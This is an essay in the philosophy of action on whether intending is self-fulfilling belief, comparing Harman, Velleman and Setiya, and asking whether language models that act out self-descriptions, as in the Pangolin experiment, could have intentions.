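# Intention as Self-Fulfilling Belief, and Whether Language Models Fit the Account

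## What an intention is, and what a language model is

Cognitivism about intention is a family of views in the philosophy of action on which intending to do something is, or at least involves, believing that one will do it. The best-known versions add that the belief helps to make itself true. Philosophers developed the view with human beings in mind, but language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now seem to offer another case. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained models on text describing a fictitious chatbot, Pangolin, that answers in German. The text included no examples of German answers, yet a model prompted to reply as Pangolin sometimes replied in German. This raises the question of what state of the model caused the German replies.

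The training seems to have supplied only information, so the most obvious explanation of the model's behaviour is something like a belief that Pangolin answers in German. But beliefs of that sort do not usually lead people to act. A person can know that her neighbours speak German at breakfast without wanting to join in. If she started speaking German after hearing that this is what she does, her friends would look for a motive, such as wanting to please someone or to practise the language. Whether a model also needs a motive depends partly on what an intention is and partly on what a language model is.

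### Intending, wanting and predicting

Suppose Hannah intends to paint her kitchen on Saturday. On Wednesday she already has this intention for the future, though she hasn't even bought a brush. On Friday she drives to the hardware shop with the intention of painting the kitchen, and that further aim explains the drive. On Saturday she is up a ladder, painting intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), an entry by the cognitivist Kieran Setiya, describes the field's main task as finding what unites these three cases. Most philosophers now try to explain what unites them by a mental state. On this view, Hannah intends to paint, and her intending explains both the drive and the painting. Followers of Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* appeared in 1957, tend to resist this. They hold that someone who intends to paint is already on the way to painting,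 however little has happened so far. Asking which state led a language model to act assumes the majority view, at least for the sake of the inquiry.

The state also has to produce the action in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of someone who intends to shake as a signal to a confederate. The intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. He shakes because he intended to, but he does not shake intentionally. Philosophers disagree about what the right way is, and some think the problem is hopeless. So an experimenter who traces a model's German output back to some internal state has not yet shown that the state is an intention.

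A person can want to do something without intending to do it. Hannah would also like to spend Saturday at the lake. She can want to go to the lake and paint the kitchen on the same afternoon without any confusion, but if she intends to do both, knowing that she has time for only one, she is making a mistake. Intending to do something means being settled on doing it. Michael Bratman argues that even a person's strongest desire falls short of this, because a desire need not commit her to act. An intention controls what she does when the time comes. She is disposed to keep it without constantly reconsidering it, and she reasons from it, for example by concluding that she needs a ladder if she is going to paint. Nearly everyone agrees that whoever intends to do something also wants to do it, in the thin sense in which trying to get a thing is the basic sign of wanting it. Someone who keeps a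 promise reluctantly wants to keep it only in that sense.

An intention also differs from a prediction. Hannah expects her shoulder to ache on Sunday but does not intend it to. The difference is obvious here, but the wording of a statement about one's own future often leaves it open. In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler borrow Anscombe's example "I am going to fail this exam". From a student who has not studied, this is a prediction based on evidence. From a student who sees some point in failing, such as impressing a love interest, it expresses an intention. If asked why, the first student will cite causes that make failure likely, and the second will say what failing is good for.

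Predicting and intending also differ in how a person should respond to bad news. If someone merely predicts that she will pass an exam, and then learns that it is much harder than she thought, she ought to lower her estimate, but if she intends to pass, she may reasonably study harder instead. As Marušić and Schwenkler stress, studying harder is not always rational, since the result may not be worth the effort, and she has to give up the belief that she will pass if passing turns out to be impossible. This is probably the most useful of the distinctions for thinking about models because it affects behaviour, so an experimenter can introduce an obstacle and observe what the model does.

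### Belief, desire and direction of fit

Belief-desire psychology, which descends from David Hume, explains Hannah's painting by her desire for a lighter kitchen and her belief that painting it would make it lighter. Without the desire, the belief would not move her to paint. Sinhababu (2009) states the view precisely in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*. Every action requires a desire and a belief about means to ends, and no other mental state. Reasoning can yield a new desire only if some desire was among its premises. How strongly a person is moved depends on how strong the desire is and how probable she thinks it is that the action will satisfy it. This theory has no obvious need for intention as a separate state. Donald Davidson at first held that mentioning the intention with which someone acts only redescribes the action in terms of a desire and a belief.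 He gave that up because of cases like Hannah's Wednesday, when there is no action yet to redescribe.

Humeans usually distinguish belief from desire by direction of fit. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, retell Anscombe's illustration. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If the man's purchases do not match his list, he has made a mistake in shopping, but if they do not match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Belief is like the record, which has to match the world, and desire is like the list, which the world has to match. Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, replaced the metaphor with a difference in what the states do. Roughly, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person perceives that it is not so, whereas a desire that it be so tends to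 persist and disposes her to bring it about. From this he argued for the Humean view. To have a motivating reason is to have a goal, a goal is a state that the world must fit, and only desires are states of that kind.

The definition of belief by direction of fit faces counterexamples. A driver on a hot road sees what look like puddles but still believes the road is dry, because she discounts the appearance. Requiring that she believe what she sees would fix this case but make the definition circular, and Sobel and Copp think every version runs into one of these two problems. They also describe a football fan whose desire for a team to win fades as the team starts to lose, which is how beliefs are supposed to behave. Intention fits no better, since a new desire not to go to Paris tends to dislodge the intention to go. Direction of fit is perhaps best treated as a rough guide to how beliefs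 and desires normally work, and arguments about people or models are weak if they depend on its being an exact test.

Suppose that Hannah climbs the ladder on Saturday because she believes she will paint on Saturday, and that no desire is involved. Her belief, which is supposed to fit the facts, would then be producing them by moving her to act, which Humeans think only a desire can do. A Humean can reply that there is a desire in the background, such as a wish to be someone who does what she expects of herself. Or the Humean can call the state a desire because it moves her. The second reply is weak because it makes the theory true by definition, and Sinhababu avoids it by giving desire other marks as well. For example, desiring something makes the thought of getting it pleasant and draws attention to whatever the person associates with it. He also claims less than some Humeans do, since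 he holds that the theory is true of human beings but thinks it could be false of other possible agents. A language model moved by belief alone would therefore be compatible with his version, but it would count against Humeans who think that nothing could be an agent without desires.

Weak cognitivism is the view that whoever intends to do something believes that they will do it. Strong cognitivism is the view that the intention is itself a special kind of belief, and the theories of Gilbert Harman, J. David Velleman and Setiya differ mainly over what makes it special. Clark illustrates the difference between the two views in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief* with an analogy. A planet must orbit a star, but the star is not part of the planet. Similarly, a weak cognitivist can say that an intention requires a belief and still deny that the belief is part of the intention.

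For Clark, to believe something is to represent it as true in such a way that one has made an error if it is false. A person who assumes something for the sake of argument also represents it as true, but makes no error if it turns out false. When a chatbot speaks in character, it will matter a good deal whether it believes what it says or only assumes it. A belief is self-fulfilling when holding it helps make it true. Not every self-fulfilling belief is an intention. An anxious speaker's conviction that she will stumble over a word may well make her stumble, but she does not intend to.

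### The network and the Assistant

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers make one in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the weights so that the network gets better at predicting how a document continues, using an enormous collection of books, web pages and code. The result is a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates what this task demands with a story in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a network needs some model of what David wants and what Linda does not know. So a base model can already represent beliefs, desires and intentions, in the sense that it can write characters who have them, but this does not settle whether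 it has any of its own.

The text that a user or developer gives the network is the prompt. The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any text so far it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. For a prompt *c*, the probability of a whole reply made of tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ is therefore a product:

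P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | *c*) = P(*x*₁ | *c*) × P(*x*₂ | *c*, *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *c*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

When the model is asked about the weather, the network gives some German word a high enough probability as the first token, and the program draws it. After that, a German continuation is likely anyway, as it would be for almost any text that starts in German. No step in this procedure selects "a German answer" as a whole. The weights stay fixed throughout, so anything the model has learned about Pangolin is already in them when the conversation begins. The network has to compute whatever is active during the reply from those weights and the text so far. We could therefore look for an intention either in a lasting state of the weights, which would be closer to what Hannah has on Wednesday, or in a state active while the network produces the words, which would be closer to what she has on the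 ladder.

In the second stage, post-training, developers format the text as dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the weights to make the Assistant's replies more helpful, more accurate or less harmful. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, distinguish the network from the Assistant. The Assistant is a character, like David in the story, and the network produces its replies. Outside the dialogue format, the character may not appear. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the dialogue format, it continued with the kind of code that surrounds text in a programmer's notebook file instead of writing a poem, apparently treating the request as a line in such a file.

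On their view, it makes sense to ascribe beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as readers do to characters in novels, but it is much riskier to ascribe them to the network. They leave open whether all of a chatbot's goal-directed behaviour comes from the character or some of it comes from the network itself. "The model believes that it answers in German" could therefore refer either to what the Assistant believes about itself or to what the network has stored about a character. In the GPT-3 models that Berglund and colleagues trained, even the character was minimal, because these were base models without post-training and Pangolin existed only in the training sentences and the prompt.

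A self-description is a statement about how a model behaves or what it is like, which the model learns in training or receives in the prompt. Declarative training is training on statements that a model behaves in some way, with no examples of the behaviour. It differs from training on demonstrations, where the developers show the network dialogues in which the Assistant does the thing in question. Declarative training has moved well beyond toy chatbots. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic trains on synthetic documents about Claude's character, alongside more conventional methods. (They also use fictional stories about AIs that behave well. A story of that kind depicts the conduct it is meant to teach, so it is not a pure case of declarative training.)

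The documents they tested came in several styles, and the differences matter a great deal philosophically. Some described how Claude tends to be, which has the form of a prediction. Others stated that Claude prefers to do a certain thing, which ascribes a desire, and others described what Anthropic wants Claude to be like. If a model trained on the second kind then acts accordingly, a Humean can say that the training produced a desire by describing one. The Pangolin sentences don't support that reading, because they mention only what the chatbot does. But a Humean could still locate the desire in the network's general tendency, left over from pretraining, to continue a text in whatever way its training documents make likely, if such a tendency deserves to be called a desire. Or the model may have no state settled enough to count as an intention, only a learned link between a name and a language.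 The question is therefore which state, if any, plays the role of intention when a model acts out a description of itself.

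## Harman, Velleman and Setiya on intention as belief

### Knowing what one is doing

Suppose Hannah decides, as she leaves work, to walk home instead of catching her usual bus. If a friend phones on the way and asks what she is doing, she can answer at once, without looking at her feet or working out from the street signs where she seems to be heading. She could have given much the same answer before she had taken a step. Anscombe called this knowledge without observation and treated it as a mark of intentional action. If someone asks a man why he is sawing a plank, and he says he didn't know that he was, then he is not sawing it intentionally.

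Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, argues that the feeling of her own limbs moving can't fully explain how Hannah knows what she is doing. Feedback from the muscles takes about 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain, so it arrives after the movement has started, but a teacher who has planned what to write on the board knows what she is going to write before she starts. The feedback is also about the wrong things. Hannah could learn from it that her left leg is swinging forward, but what she knows is that she is walking home, and she probably has no idea which muscles she is using.

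Anscombe also called this knowledge "practical knowledge", and she took from Thomas Aquinas the remark that it is "the cause of what it understands". Hannah knows that the bus is late because it is late, but her knowledge that she is walking home seems to come before the fact. On Newstead's reading of Anscombe, this knowledge makes Hannah's movements the action they are, a case of walking home rather than drifting in that direction, and it makes no sense to ask what her intention is apart from the action it informs. Cognitivists mostly take the remark to mean roughly that the thought of walking home sets Hannah's legs in motion, which is not what Anscombe meant.

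It is also unclear whether Anscombe thought practical knowledge involves belief. Campbell, in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, suggests that it involves intention in the way that ordinary knowledge involves belief, which leaves belief out of practical knowledge. So Anscombe is a forerunner of cognitivism in a limited sense. Cognitivists accept her claim that people know what they are intentionally doing, add the usual assumption that knowing something entails believing it, and conclude that people believe they are doing what they are intentionally doing.

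Paul Grice reached a similar conclusion in 1971 from an imagined conversation. A man says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, and a friend says he will enjoy it. The man replies that he may not be there, because the police are going to ask him some awkward questions that afternoon and he could be in prison by the evening. The friend reasonably complains that the man should have said he intended to go if he wasn't in prison, or that he would probably go. Levy (2018), in *Why Cognitivism?*, quotes Grice as concluding that saying without qualification that someone intends to do something implies or suggests that he does not think it doubtful whether he will do it.

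In Grice's theory, though, the belief comes after the will is settled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that people infer what they are going to do from the condition of their will and what they know about their abilities, and that this condition of the will cannot itself involve the belief. Hannah is already set on walking home, notices this, and concludes that she will. Her belief may be accurate, but it isn't self-fulfilling, since she would walk home just as surely without it. Harman, Velleman and Setiya all wanted the state that contains or involves the belief to help bring about her walk home.

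### An intention that refers to itself

Harman (1999), in *Reasoning, Meaning, and Mind*, reprints an edited version of "Practical Reasoning", the 1976 paper in which he set out his theory. He holds that anyone who intends to do something believes she will do it, and he deals with uncertainty much as Grice did. Albert intends to be in Rome next summer but admits that he might change his mind. If we take that possibility seriously, he intends and believes only that he will be in Rome provided he doesn't change his mind. If we set it aside, he both intends to be there and believes that he will be. His doubts qualify the intention and the belief equally, so they don't show that he has the intention without the belief.

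Harman also insists that intentions are real causes. Beliefs and desires can't explain an action on their own, because a person has to turn them into an intention before she can act. She does this by practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to intend rather than theoretical reasoning about what to believe. Since intending brings a belief with it, both kinds of reasoning have to produce a coherent picture of the future, and such a picture is better, other things being equal, if it leaves less unexplained. Suppose Hannah expects to be home by six. Her picture of the evening should explain how she gets there, and if she intends to get there, the explanation is the means she will use. If she were instead predicting that she would fall, the explanation might be that somebody was about to pull the rug from under her. Harman thinks the old rule that whoever wills the end must will the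 means is the same demand for explanation, applied to plans.

Harman's most distinctive thesis is that an intention refers to itself. Hannah's intention to walk home is the intention that, because of this very intention, she will walk home. Harman's argument starts from the claim that intending to walk involves believing that she will. Hannah would take the bus out of habit, so she has no grounds for that belief unless she also believes that she intends to walk and that this intention will get her to do it. She therefore can't reasonably form the intention without thinking of it as effective.

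She also needs some idea of how her intention will be effective. She may picture herself turning left at the door and following the river, or just expect to find a route as she goes. This idea is her plan, and for Harman her plan is part of what she intends. So she intends that her intention will lead her home in a certain way. If the intention mentioned in her plan were a second one, it would need its own plan mentioning a third, and so on without end. Harman stops the regress by making the intention she has and the intention her plan mentions the same one.

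One of Harman's examples supports the idea that what a person intends includes the route from intention to action. Mabel intends to bring Ted back to her driveway and run him over there. As she backs out to fetch him, Ted happens to walk past, and she runs him over without seeing him. She intended to kill him by running him over in her driveway, and she did so, but she did not kill him intentionally. Harman explains this by saying that she did not do what she intended, because her intention included a plan of how it would lead to Ted's death and events did not follow the plan. If she also wished him dead, her wish still came true, since a wish contains no such plan.

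The thesis in this form covers only what Harman calls positive intentions. If Hannah had decided to take the bus as usual, she would not have thought that she was taking it because of her decision, since she would have taken it anyway. Harman calls this a negative intention, because it would only have kept her from reopening the question and perhaps deciding to walk. Intentions can also be conditional, such as intending to walk if it stays dry. Intentions of all three kinds settle a question. Once Hannah has decided to walk, for example, she can think about dinner and take it for granted that she will pass the fish shop on foot.

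Self-reference isn't enough to distinguish intentions from predictions, and Harman credits the counterexample to Derek Parfit. An insomniac lies in bed convinced that he will stay awake. The conviction keeps him awake, and he knows that it does. He has concluded that he will stay awake because of this very conclusion, which is exactly the form that Harman gives to an intention. Yet he doesn't intend to stay awake, and presumably wants to fall asleep.

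Harman distinguishes the two conclusions by how they were reached. The insomniac reached his by theoretical reasoning, from what he knows about the effect of his own worrying. A student who resolves to stay awake and finish an essay reaches hers by practical reasoning, in which a conclusion can be favoured because it helps to satisfy her desires. Harman thinks that many of the things we call desires are only dispositions to form intentions, and explaining intention in terms of those would be circular. He therefore appeals to intrinsic desires, such as hunger and thirst, which he treats as basic states that come and go in ways that changes in a person's intentions don't explain.

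The connection between an intention and these desires can be loose. Sometimes a person forms an intention mainly because it is useful to have the matter settled. Intentions also have some inertia, so Hannah may still intend to walk after she has stopped caring about fresh air, as long as walking doesn't interfere with anything she wants now.

Practical reasoning is not sufficient for an intention either. Blaise Pascal argued that there is a good practical reason to believe in God, because God, if he exists, rewards believers. Even if Pascal could have acquired the belief at will by following this argument, it would not have been an intention that God exist, because Pascal did not think that God's existence depended on his believing in it. Harman therefore combines the two conditions. On his view, an intention is a conclusion, reached by practical reasoning, that this very conclusion guarantees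 that something will happen.

This definition seems to count too much as intended. Hannah expects that her walk will wear down her shoes, and she knows that her decision will bring this about, but she doesn't intend to wear them down. Harman handles such cases with the rule that a person should use theoretical reasoning to reach any conclusion she can reach that way. Given that Hannah is going to walk, she can simply predict the worn soles, so wearing them down is not part of her intention. With only this rule, however, she might go on to predict the walk as well and never decide anything. Harman therefore adds a second rule, that a person should not predict that she will make a decision if she could make it now. The second rule matters for language models because a system that learns about its own conduct from descriptions might be able to predict all of it. On Harman's theory, such a system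 would then have no intentions, however accurate its predictions were.

Harman's papers differ on whether an intention is a belief. In "Practical Reasoning" he says that an intention involves a belief. He treats intentions as psychological states that are on a par with beliefs and that we cannot analyse in terms of anything else, so Levy associates him with weak cognitivism. But one example in the paper favours the strong view, that an intention is a belief. Harman imagines that Pascal is convinced God will send him to heaven if he believes that God will, and that Pascal can adopt this belief at will. Harman says that the belief would then not be distinct from an intention to go to heaven. The definition of an intention as a conclusion that something will happen also seems to favour the strong view, at least on the ordinary meaning of "conclusion", because such a conclusion is hard to distinguish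 from a belief that the thing will happen.

Harman went further in "Willing and Intending" (1986). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held there that an intention is a belief about what one is doing or going to do that has the power to guide and motivate action through practical thought. This is strong cognitivism. It distinguishes intentions by what the belief goes on to do, whereas Harman's 1976 account distinguished them by the reasoning that produced them.

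### Expectation and the wish to understand oneself

In *Practical Reflection* (1989), Velleman identified intentions with beliefs that meet certain further conditions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, probably no one holds that intending is just believing. Velleman defines intentions as expectations that are self-fulfilling, that are "motivated by a desire for their fulfillment", and that represent themselves as being all this. When Hannah decides to walk home, she expects to walk, her expectation will lead her to walk, she has formed it because she wants to walk, and she is aware of how these facts are connected.

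The insomniac helps to show why Velleman needs each condition. Suppose a man wants to stay awake to hear the end of a cricket match in Australia, but has no idea whether he will. He has a desire but no expectation, so nothing is settled. Suppose he also expects to stay awake, but only because the neighbours are having a party. He would stay awake whether or not he expected to, so he is only predicting something he wants.

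In the original case, the man's expectation keeps him awake, and he knows it, but he wants to sleep. Holton (2009) uses this case in his lecture notes, *Velleman on Intention*, to explain the condition about desire. We wouldn't say that the insomniac intends to stay awake, but saying so becomes much more plausible if a desire to stay awake lies behind his belief. The last condition presumably deals with someone who doesn't understand his own situation. Suppose the cricket fan's wish to stay awake has led him to expect that he will, and this expectation keeps him awake, but he thinks the coffee explains both. The right causes are in place, but from his point of view he is only predicting that he will stay awake.

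None of this explains how expecting to walk gets anyone to walk. The insomniac's expectation works by making him anxious, and Hannah's has to work in some other way. Velleman's answer is that she also has a much more general desire, to know what she is doing. As the *Philosophical Review*'s 1992 notice of *Practical Reflection* quotes him, this desire disposes people to undertake only actions that they are aware of expecting themselves to perform. Once Hannah expects to walk home, getting on the bus would mean doing something she did not expect, and she would rather not lose track of what she is doing. That gives her a motive to walk on top of whatever appeal the walk already had. If she forgot, halfway across the bridge, where she was going and why, she would probably stop until she remembered, although her legs would be no more tired and she would like fresh air as much as before.

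Velleman regards the will as a by-product of curiosity and self-awareness. A curious creature wants to understand what goes on around it, and once it realises that it is part of the world, it wants to understand its own behaviour too. It can forecast the weather correctly only by fitting the forecast to the weather, but it can also make a forecast of its own behaviour correct by acting accordingly. So a curious, self-aware creature will tend to do what it expects itself to do, and if it forms those expectations in light of what it wants, it can make decisions without a separate faculty for choosing.

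On this view, practical reasoning is a kind of theoretical reasoning. Hannah, standing at the office door, is asking what she is going to do, and her question differs from one about the weather only because her answer will make itself true. Velleman compares intending to a diner's telling the waiter "I'll have the salad". She predicts her lunch and orders it in the same words, and he thinks an intention can likewise both match the facts and shape them, which would give it both directions of fit. The *Philosophical Review*'s reviewer objects that the order comes first and the prediction depends on it. It is also unclear what entitles the diner to her prediction before she has any evidence for it, and all three theories face some form of this difficulty.

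Ordinary desires still play a part in Velleman's theory. In *Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, he distinguishes being motivated from acting for a reason, and criticises Davidson for conflating the two. A desire and a belief can move someone to act without her responding to anything as a justification, and in that case she isn't acting for a reason. Velleman explains the difference by appealing to the wish to do what makes sense. Hannah's liking for fresh air motivates her to walk, but it also makes walking intelligible to her. If she thought of herself as someone who hates walking, the same urge would presumably make less sense to her, and she would be less likely to act on it.

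Velleman's early theory is therefore less of a break with Hume than "intention is belief" might suggest. Hannah's belief moves her only in combination with a desire, even if it is the unusual desire to be intelligible to herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Velleman later replaced the desire for self-knowledge with a sub-personal aim or disposition, a tendency in how the mind works that need not be anything the person wants. This revision makes his theory easier to apply to a language model. It is very hard to tell whether a neural network wants to understand itself, but an experimenter can at least test whether it has a standing tendency to make its behaviour fit what it has learned about itself.

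### A belief that moves by itself

Setiya starts from Anscombe's view and changes it in two ways, according to *Setiya on intentional action* (2009), a blog post about his theory. First, he requires belief rather than knowledge, so a person acts intentionally only if she believes that she is performing the action. Second, if she is acting for a reason, her belief covers the reason too. Hannah believes that she is walking home and that she is doing so because the evening is warm. She need not think that this is a good reason for it to be the reason she acts on.

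Setiya then asks what it is for Hannah to take the warm evening as her reason. Part of it is that she believes, without relying on observation, that the warm evening is her reason for walking. She also has an attitude to the same proposition that *Setiya on intentional action* calls "desire-like" because it motivates her to walk. The belief and this attitude are two aspects of one state, so the belief itself moves her to walk, without a separate desire.

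Her belief also refers to itself, much as Harman's intentions do. Levy quotes a requirement on means and ends from Setiya, in which one believes that one will take the means because one now intends to. If the intention is a belief, then Hannah in effect believes that she will walk home because of this very belief. Setiya disagrees with Harman's 1976 view that an intention has to be the conclusion of practical reasoning. It seems possible to intend something spontaneously and for no particular reason, as Hannah would if she just turned left at the door one evening, without any practical reasoning. So he sides with Harman's later view that a belief is an intention if it can guide and motivate action through practical thought.

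On this account, we can tell the insomniac and the student apart without asking what either of them wants or how they reached their conclusions. The student's belief that she will stay awake leads her to put the kettle on, move to a hard chair and open the window. The insomniac's belief keeps him awake only by upsetting him, which it would do even if he had never reasoned about means and ends.

Setiya's theory differs from Velleman's early theory in what it implies if Hannah has no general wish to understand herself. On Velleman's theory, her expectation of walking home would then influence her no more than an expectation about a stranger, and her choice would depend on whether her liking for the bus or her liking for fresh air was stronger. On Setiya's theory, nothing need change, because the belief itself motivates her. Velleman has the advantage of explaining why beliefs about oneself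 should affect what one does. But his mechanism looks too general, since it ought to lend some force to Hannah's expectation that she will trip on the kerb. Setiya can say that her belief about the kerb lacks the power to motivate, though he then has less to say about where her belief about walking home gets that power.

Setiya can accept much of the Humean reply that whatever moves Hannah to act is a desire, since on his view the state that moves her is desire-like. But he denies that the wanting has to be a separate state from the belief.

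That is also where the theories differ most over language models. If the Pangolin sentences gave a model only a belief about how it behaves, then on Harman's 1976 account it would also need intrinsic desires and practical reasoning that took them into account. On Velleman's early definition, one desire would have to motivate the expectation and another would have to make it effective. Setiya requires only that the belief itself guide what the model does, as the student's belief guides her and the insomniac's does not. His theory is therefore the most likely of the three to imply that a model can have an intention just by absorbing a description of itself.

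| | Harman (1976) | Velleman (1989) | Setiya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the intention a belief? | It involves one. He identified the two in 1986. | Yes, an expectation that meets further conditions | Yes, a belief that also motivates |
| Self-reference | The intention is that this very intention will lead to the action | The expectation represents itself as self-fulfilling and as motivated by a desire | The belief is that one will act because of this very belief |
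| What supplies the motive force | The intention, as a real cause distinct from belief and desire | A general desire to know what one is doing, later a sub-personal aim | The belief itself |
| What is left for desire to do | Intrinsic desires guide the reasoning that ends in the intention | One desire leads to the expectation, another makes it effective, and ordinary desires help the action make sense | No separate desire is necessary, as the belief is already desire-like |
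| Hannah decides to walk home | She reasons from what she wants to the conclusion that this conclusion will get her home on foot | She wants to walk, so she expects to, and then walks partly so as to go on knowing what she is doing | She believes that she is walking home because the evening is warm, and this belief moves her to walk |

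## Arguments for and against identifying intention with belief

Harman, Velleman and Setiya all assume that anyone who intends to do something believes that she will do it. Many philosophers think this is false, and if they are right, all three theories fail. Most arguments for the assumption are inferences to the best explanation, in which cognitivists claim that a familiar fact about intentions is easiest to understand if intending involves believing. An opponent can explain the fact another way, or describe someone who intends to do something without believing that she will.

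### "I intend to do it, but I won't"

If Hannah told a friend "I intend to paint the kitchen on Saturday, but I won't", the friend would think he had misheard. "I want to paint the kitchen on Saturday, but I won't" would sound normal. Cognitivists think the first remark is odd because Hannah takes back a belief she has just expressed. They argue that people usually express an intention by saying what they are going to do, as in "I'm going to paint the kitchen". They add that this is an assertion, just as "It's going to rain" is, and that sincere assertions express beliefs. So when Hannah sincerely says "I'm going to paint the kitchen", she expresses both an intention to paint and a belief that she will, and cognitivists think the simplest explanation is that the intention involves the belief. According to *Why Cognitivism?*, Setiya regards this as the most powerful argument for weak cognitivism.

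The odd remark is weaker evidence for cognitivism than it looks, though, because it would be just as odd if the rule were only that people shouldn't intend to do what they believe they won't do. Hannah could follow that rule and have no view about whether she will paint. Cognitivists need "I intend to paint the kitchen, but I don't know whether I will" to be odd too, but people often say things like that.

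Levy attacks the argument at two steps. First, he doubts that a statement of intention must be an assertion. Someone who says "I have a splitting headache" may be expressing the headache, as she would by groaning, and perhaps "I'm going to paint" expresses an intention in the same way. This part of his case is not very strong, because a statement of intention can be challenged in a way that a groan can't. As Anscombe pointed out, if someone says "I'm just going to get up" and then stays in bed, we can ask why she didn't get up, and she can't reply that she wasn't talking about the future.

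Levy's other objection, which Davidson had made briefly, is that the belief may come with stating an intention rather than with having one. He tests this with Moore's paradox. "It's raining, but I don't believe that it's raining" is as absurd to think as it is to say. If intending entailed believing, it should be equally absurd to decide to do something without believing one will do it, even if one never tells anyone. Levy doubts that it is. Anscombe describes a man who is determined not to break down under torture but is as certain as he can be that he will break down. People can also say "I intend to scale this mountain, but I suspect I might not make it" without contradicting themselves, which suggests that listeners only infer the belief from the way people normally talk.

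Marušić and Schwenkler reply that "I intend" works like "I believe". A man who says "I believe it's raining" instead of "It's raining" shows that he isn't sure. Similarly, the climber who says "I intend to" shows that she has only a partial intention, and with it a partial belief. This is a fair account of the wording, but it assumes that anyone who doubts whether she will do something only partly intends to do it. We have to test that assumption against cases, because how people talk can't establish it.

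### Practical knowledge

Cognitivists also argue from practical knowledge, which they take to show that people believe they are doing what they are intentionally doing. In their view, this belief does not come from observation, and the obvious alternative is that it comes from the intention. They also hold that an intention for the future is the same kind of state as an intention in action, and conclude that it involves a belief too.

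Clark gives an example about the future that parallels Anscombe's man who doesn't know that he is sawing a plank. Someone about to open a door doesn't know that there is a cat behind it. She may be going to let the cat out, but she doesn't intend to.

Levy objects to the last premise. It is surprisingly hard for "I am doing it" to be false. Hannah can be walking home even while a detour takes her the wrong way, and a baker can be making bread while he reads the newspaper and the dough rises. A pilot can be flying to Nepal although his plane is about to crash. This helps to explain how people can know what they are doing without checking. "I will do it" can more easily be false, since the pilot will not reach Nepal if his plane crashes or he changes his mind on the way. So if cognitivism explains practical knowledge, it explains too much, because it implies that people know just as effortlessly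 what they will do.

A cognitivist can point out that we know many things about the future without ruling out every mishap. A woman can know that her husband will be home at seven, even though someone might steal his car. Levy accepts this but thinks the mishaps must be remote possibilities. Someone on her way to the cafeteria may know that she will have soup, but someone who intends to visit a certain café the next time she is in Paris doesn't know that she will, because she could easily forget or lose interest.

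Levy is probably right about the café, but his objection concerns knowledge, and a person can believe that she will go to a café without knowing it. The objection does take away a reason for thinking that she believes it. If people have no special knowledge of their distant actions, there is nothing for a belief in their distant intentions to explain. The cat example doesn't help much, since having some idea that one will do something is less than believing it. Cognitivists could claim only that intentions in action involve belief, but they would then lose the thread that was supposed to connect Hannah's intention on Wednesday with her painting on Saturday. (They also have to explain what entitles anyone to such a belief before there is evidence for it.)

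### Consistency, means and ends

Cognitivists can also explain what is wrong with intending both to paint the kitchen and to spend the same afternoon at the lake. Hannah would believe that she will paint, that she will be at the lake, and that she can't do both, and these beliefs can't all be true. The rule that beliefs must be consistent already covers intentions, so we don't need a separate rule for them. Wanting both creates no such conflict, because wanting to do something doesn't involve believing that one will.

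Setiya applies the same idea to means and ends. His derivation, which Levy sets out, goes roughly like this for Hannah:

1. Hannah intends to paint the kitchen on Saturday.
2. By weak cognitivism, she believes that she will paint it.
3. She believes that she won't paint it unless she buys paint on Friday because she now intends to buy it.
4. It is irrational to hold the beliefs in 2 and 3 without believing what follows from them.
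5. So, unless she gives up one of those beliefs, she should believe that she will buy paint on Friday because she now intends to.
6. So, unless she gives up one of those beliefs, she should intend to buy paint on Friday.

The words "because she now intends to" are meant to distinguish means from side effects. Painting will also make the kitchen smell, and coherence requires Hannah to believe that too, but the kitchen will smell whether or not she intends it to.

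Bratman objects to the step from 5 to 6 on the grounds that people can be wrong about their own intentions. Suppose that on Wednesday a phone call interrupted Hannah before she had decided when to buy the paint, and she now misremembers having settled on Friday. She believes that she intends to buy the paint on Friday and that she will buy it because she intends to. One of her beliefs is false, but they are coherent. She intends to paint the kitchen but does not actually intend to buy the paint, which she knows is necessary. She therefore violates the means-end requirement even though her beliefs are coherent, so the requirement can't just be one of coherent belief.

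A strong cognitivist might answer that Hannah does intend to buy the paint, because intending to buy it just is believing that she will buy it as a result of her present intention. This has some plausibility, since someone who wrongly thinks that she decided to go to the shop on Friday may well turn up there. But if every such belief is an intention, nobody can wrongly believe that she has settled on doing something and will do it for that reason, and people do seem to make that mistake. If instead the belief must also guide and motivate her, as Setiya holds, there will be cases in which Hannah has the belief but it doesn't guide or motivate her, and Bratman needs only one such case. His objection seems to succeed against the derivation, although it doesn't show that intentions aren't beliefs.

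Bratman has his own account of why people's intentions should be consistent and why they should intend the means to their ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first argued that people who follow these norms do better in the long run at getting what they rationally want, because their plans fit together and other people can rely on them. But following a norm can be useful in general and still be the wrong choice on a particular occasion, and it is unclear why someone should follow it then. Bratman has since argued that consistency and coherence are also part of governing oneself, which is valuable in its own right.

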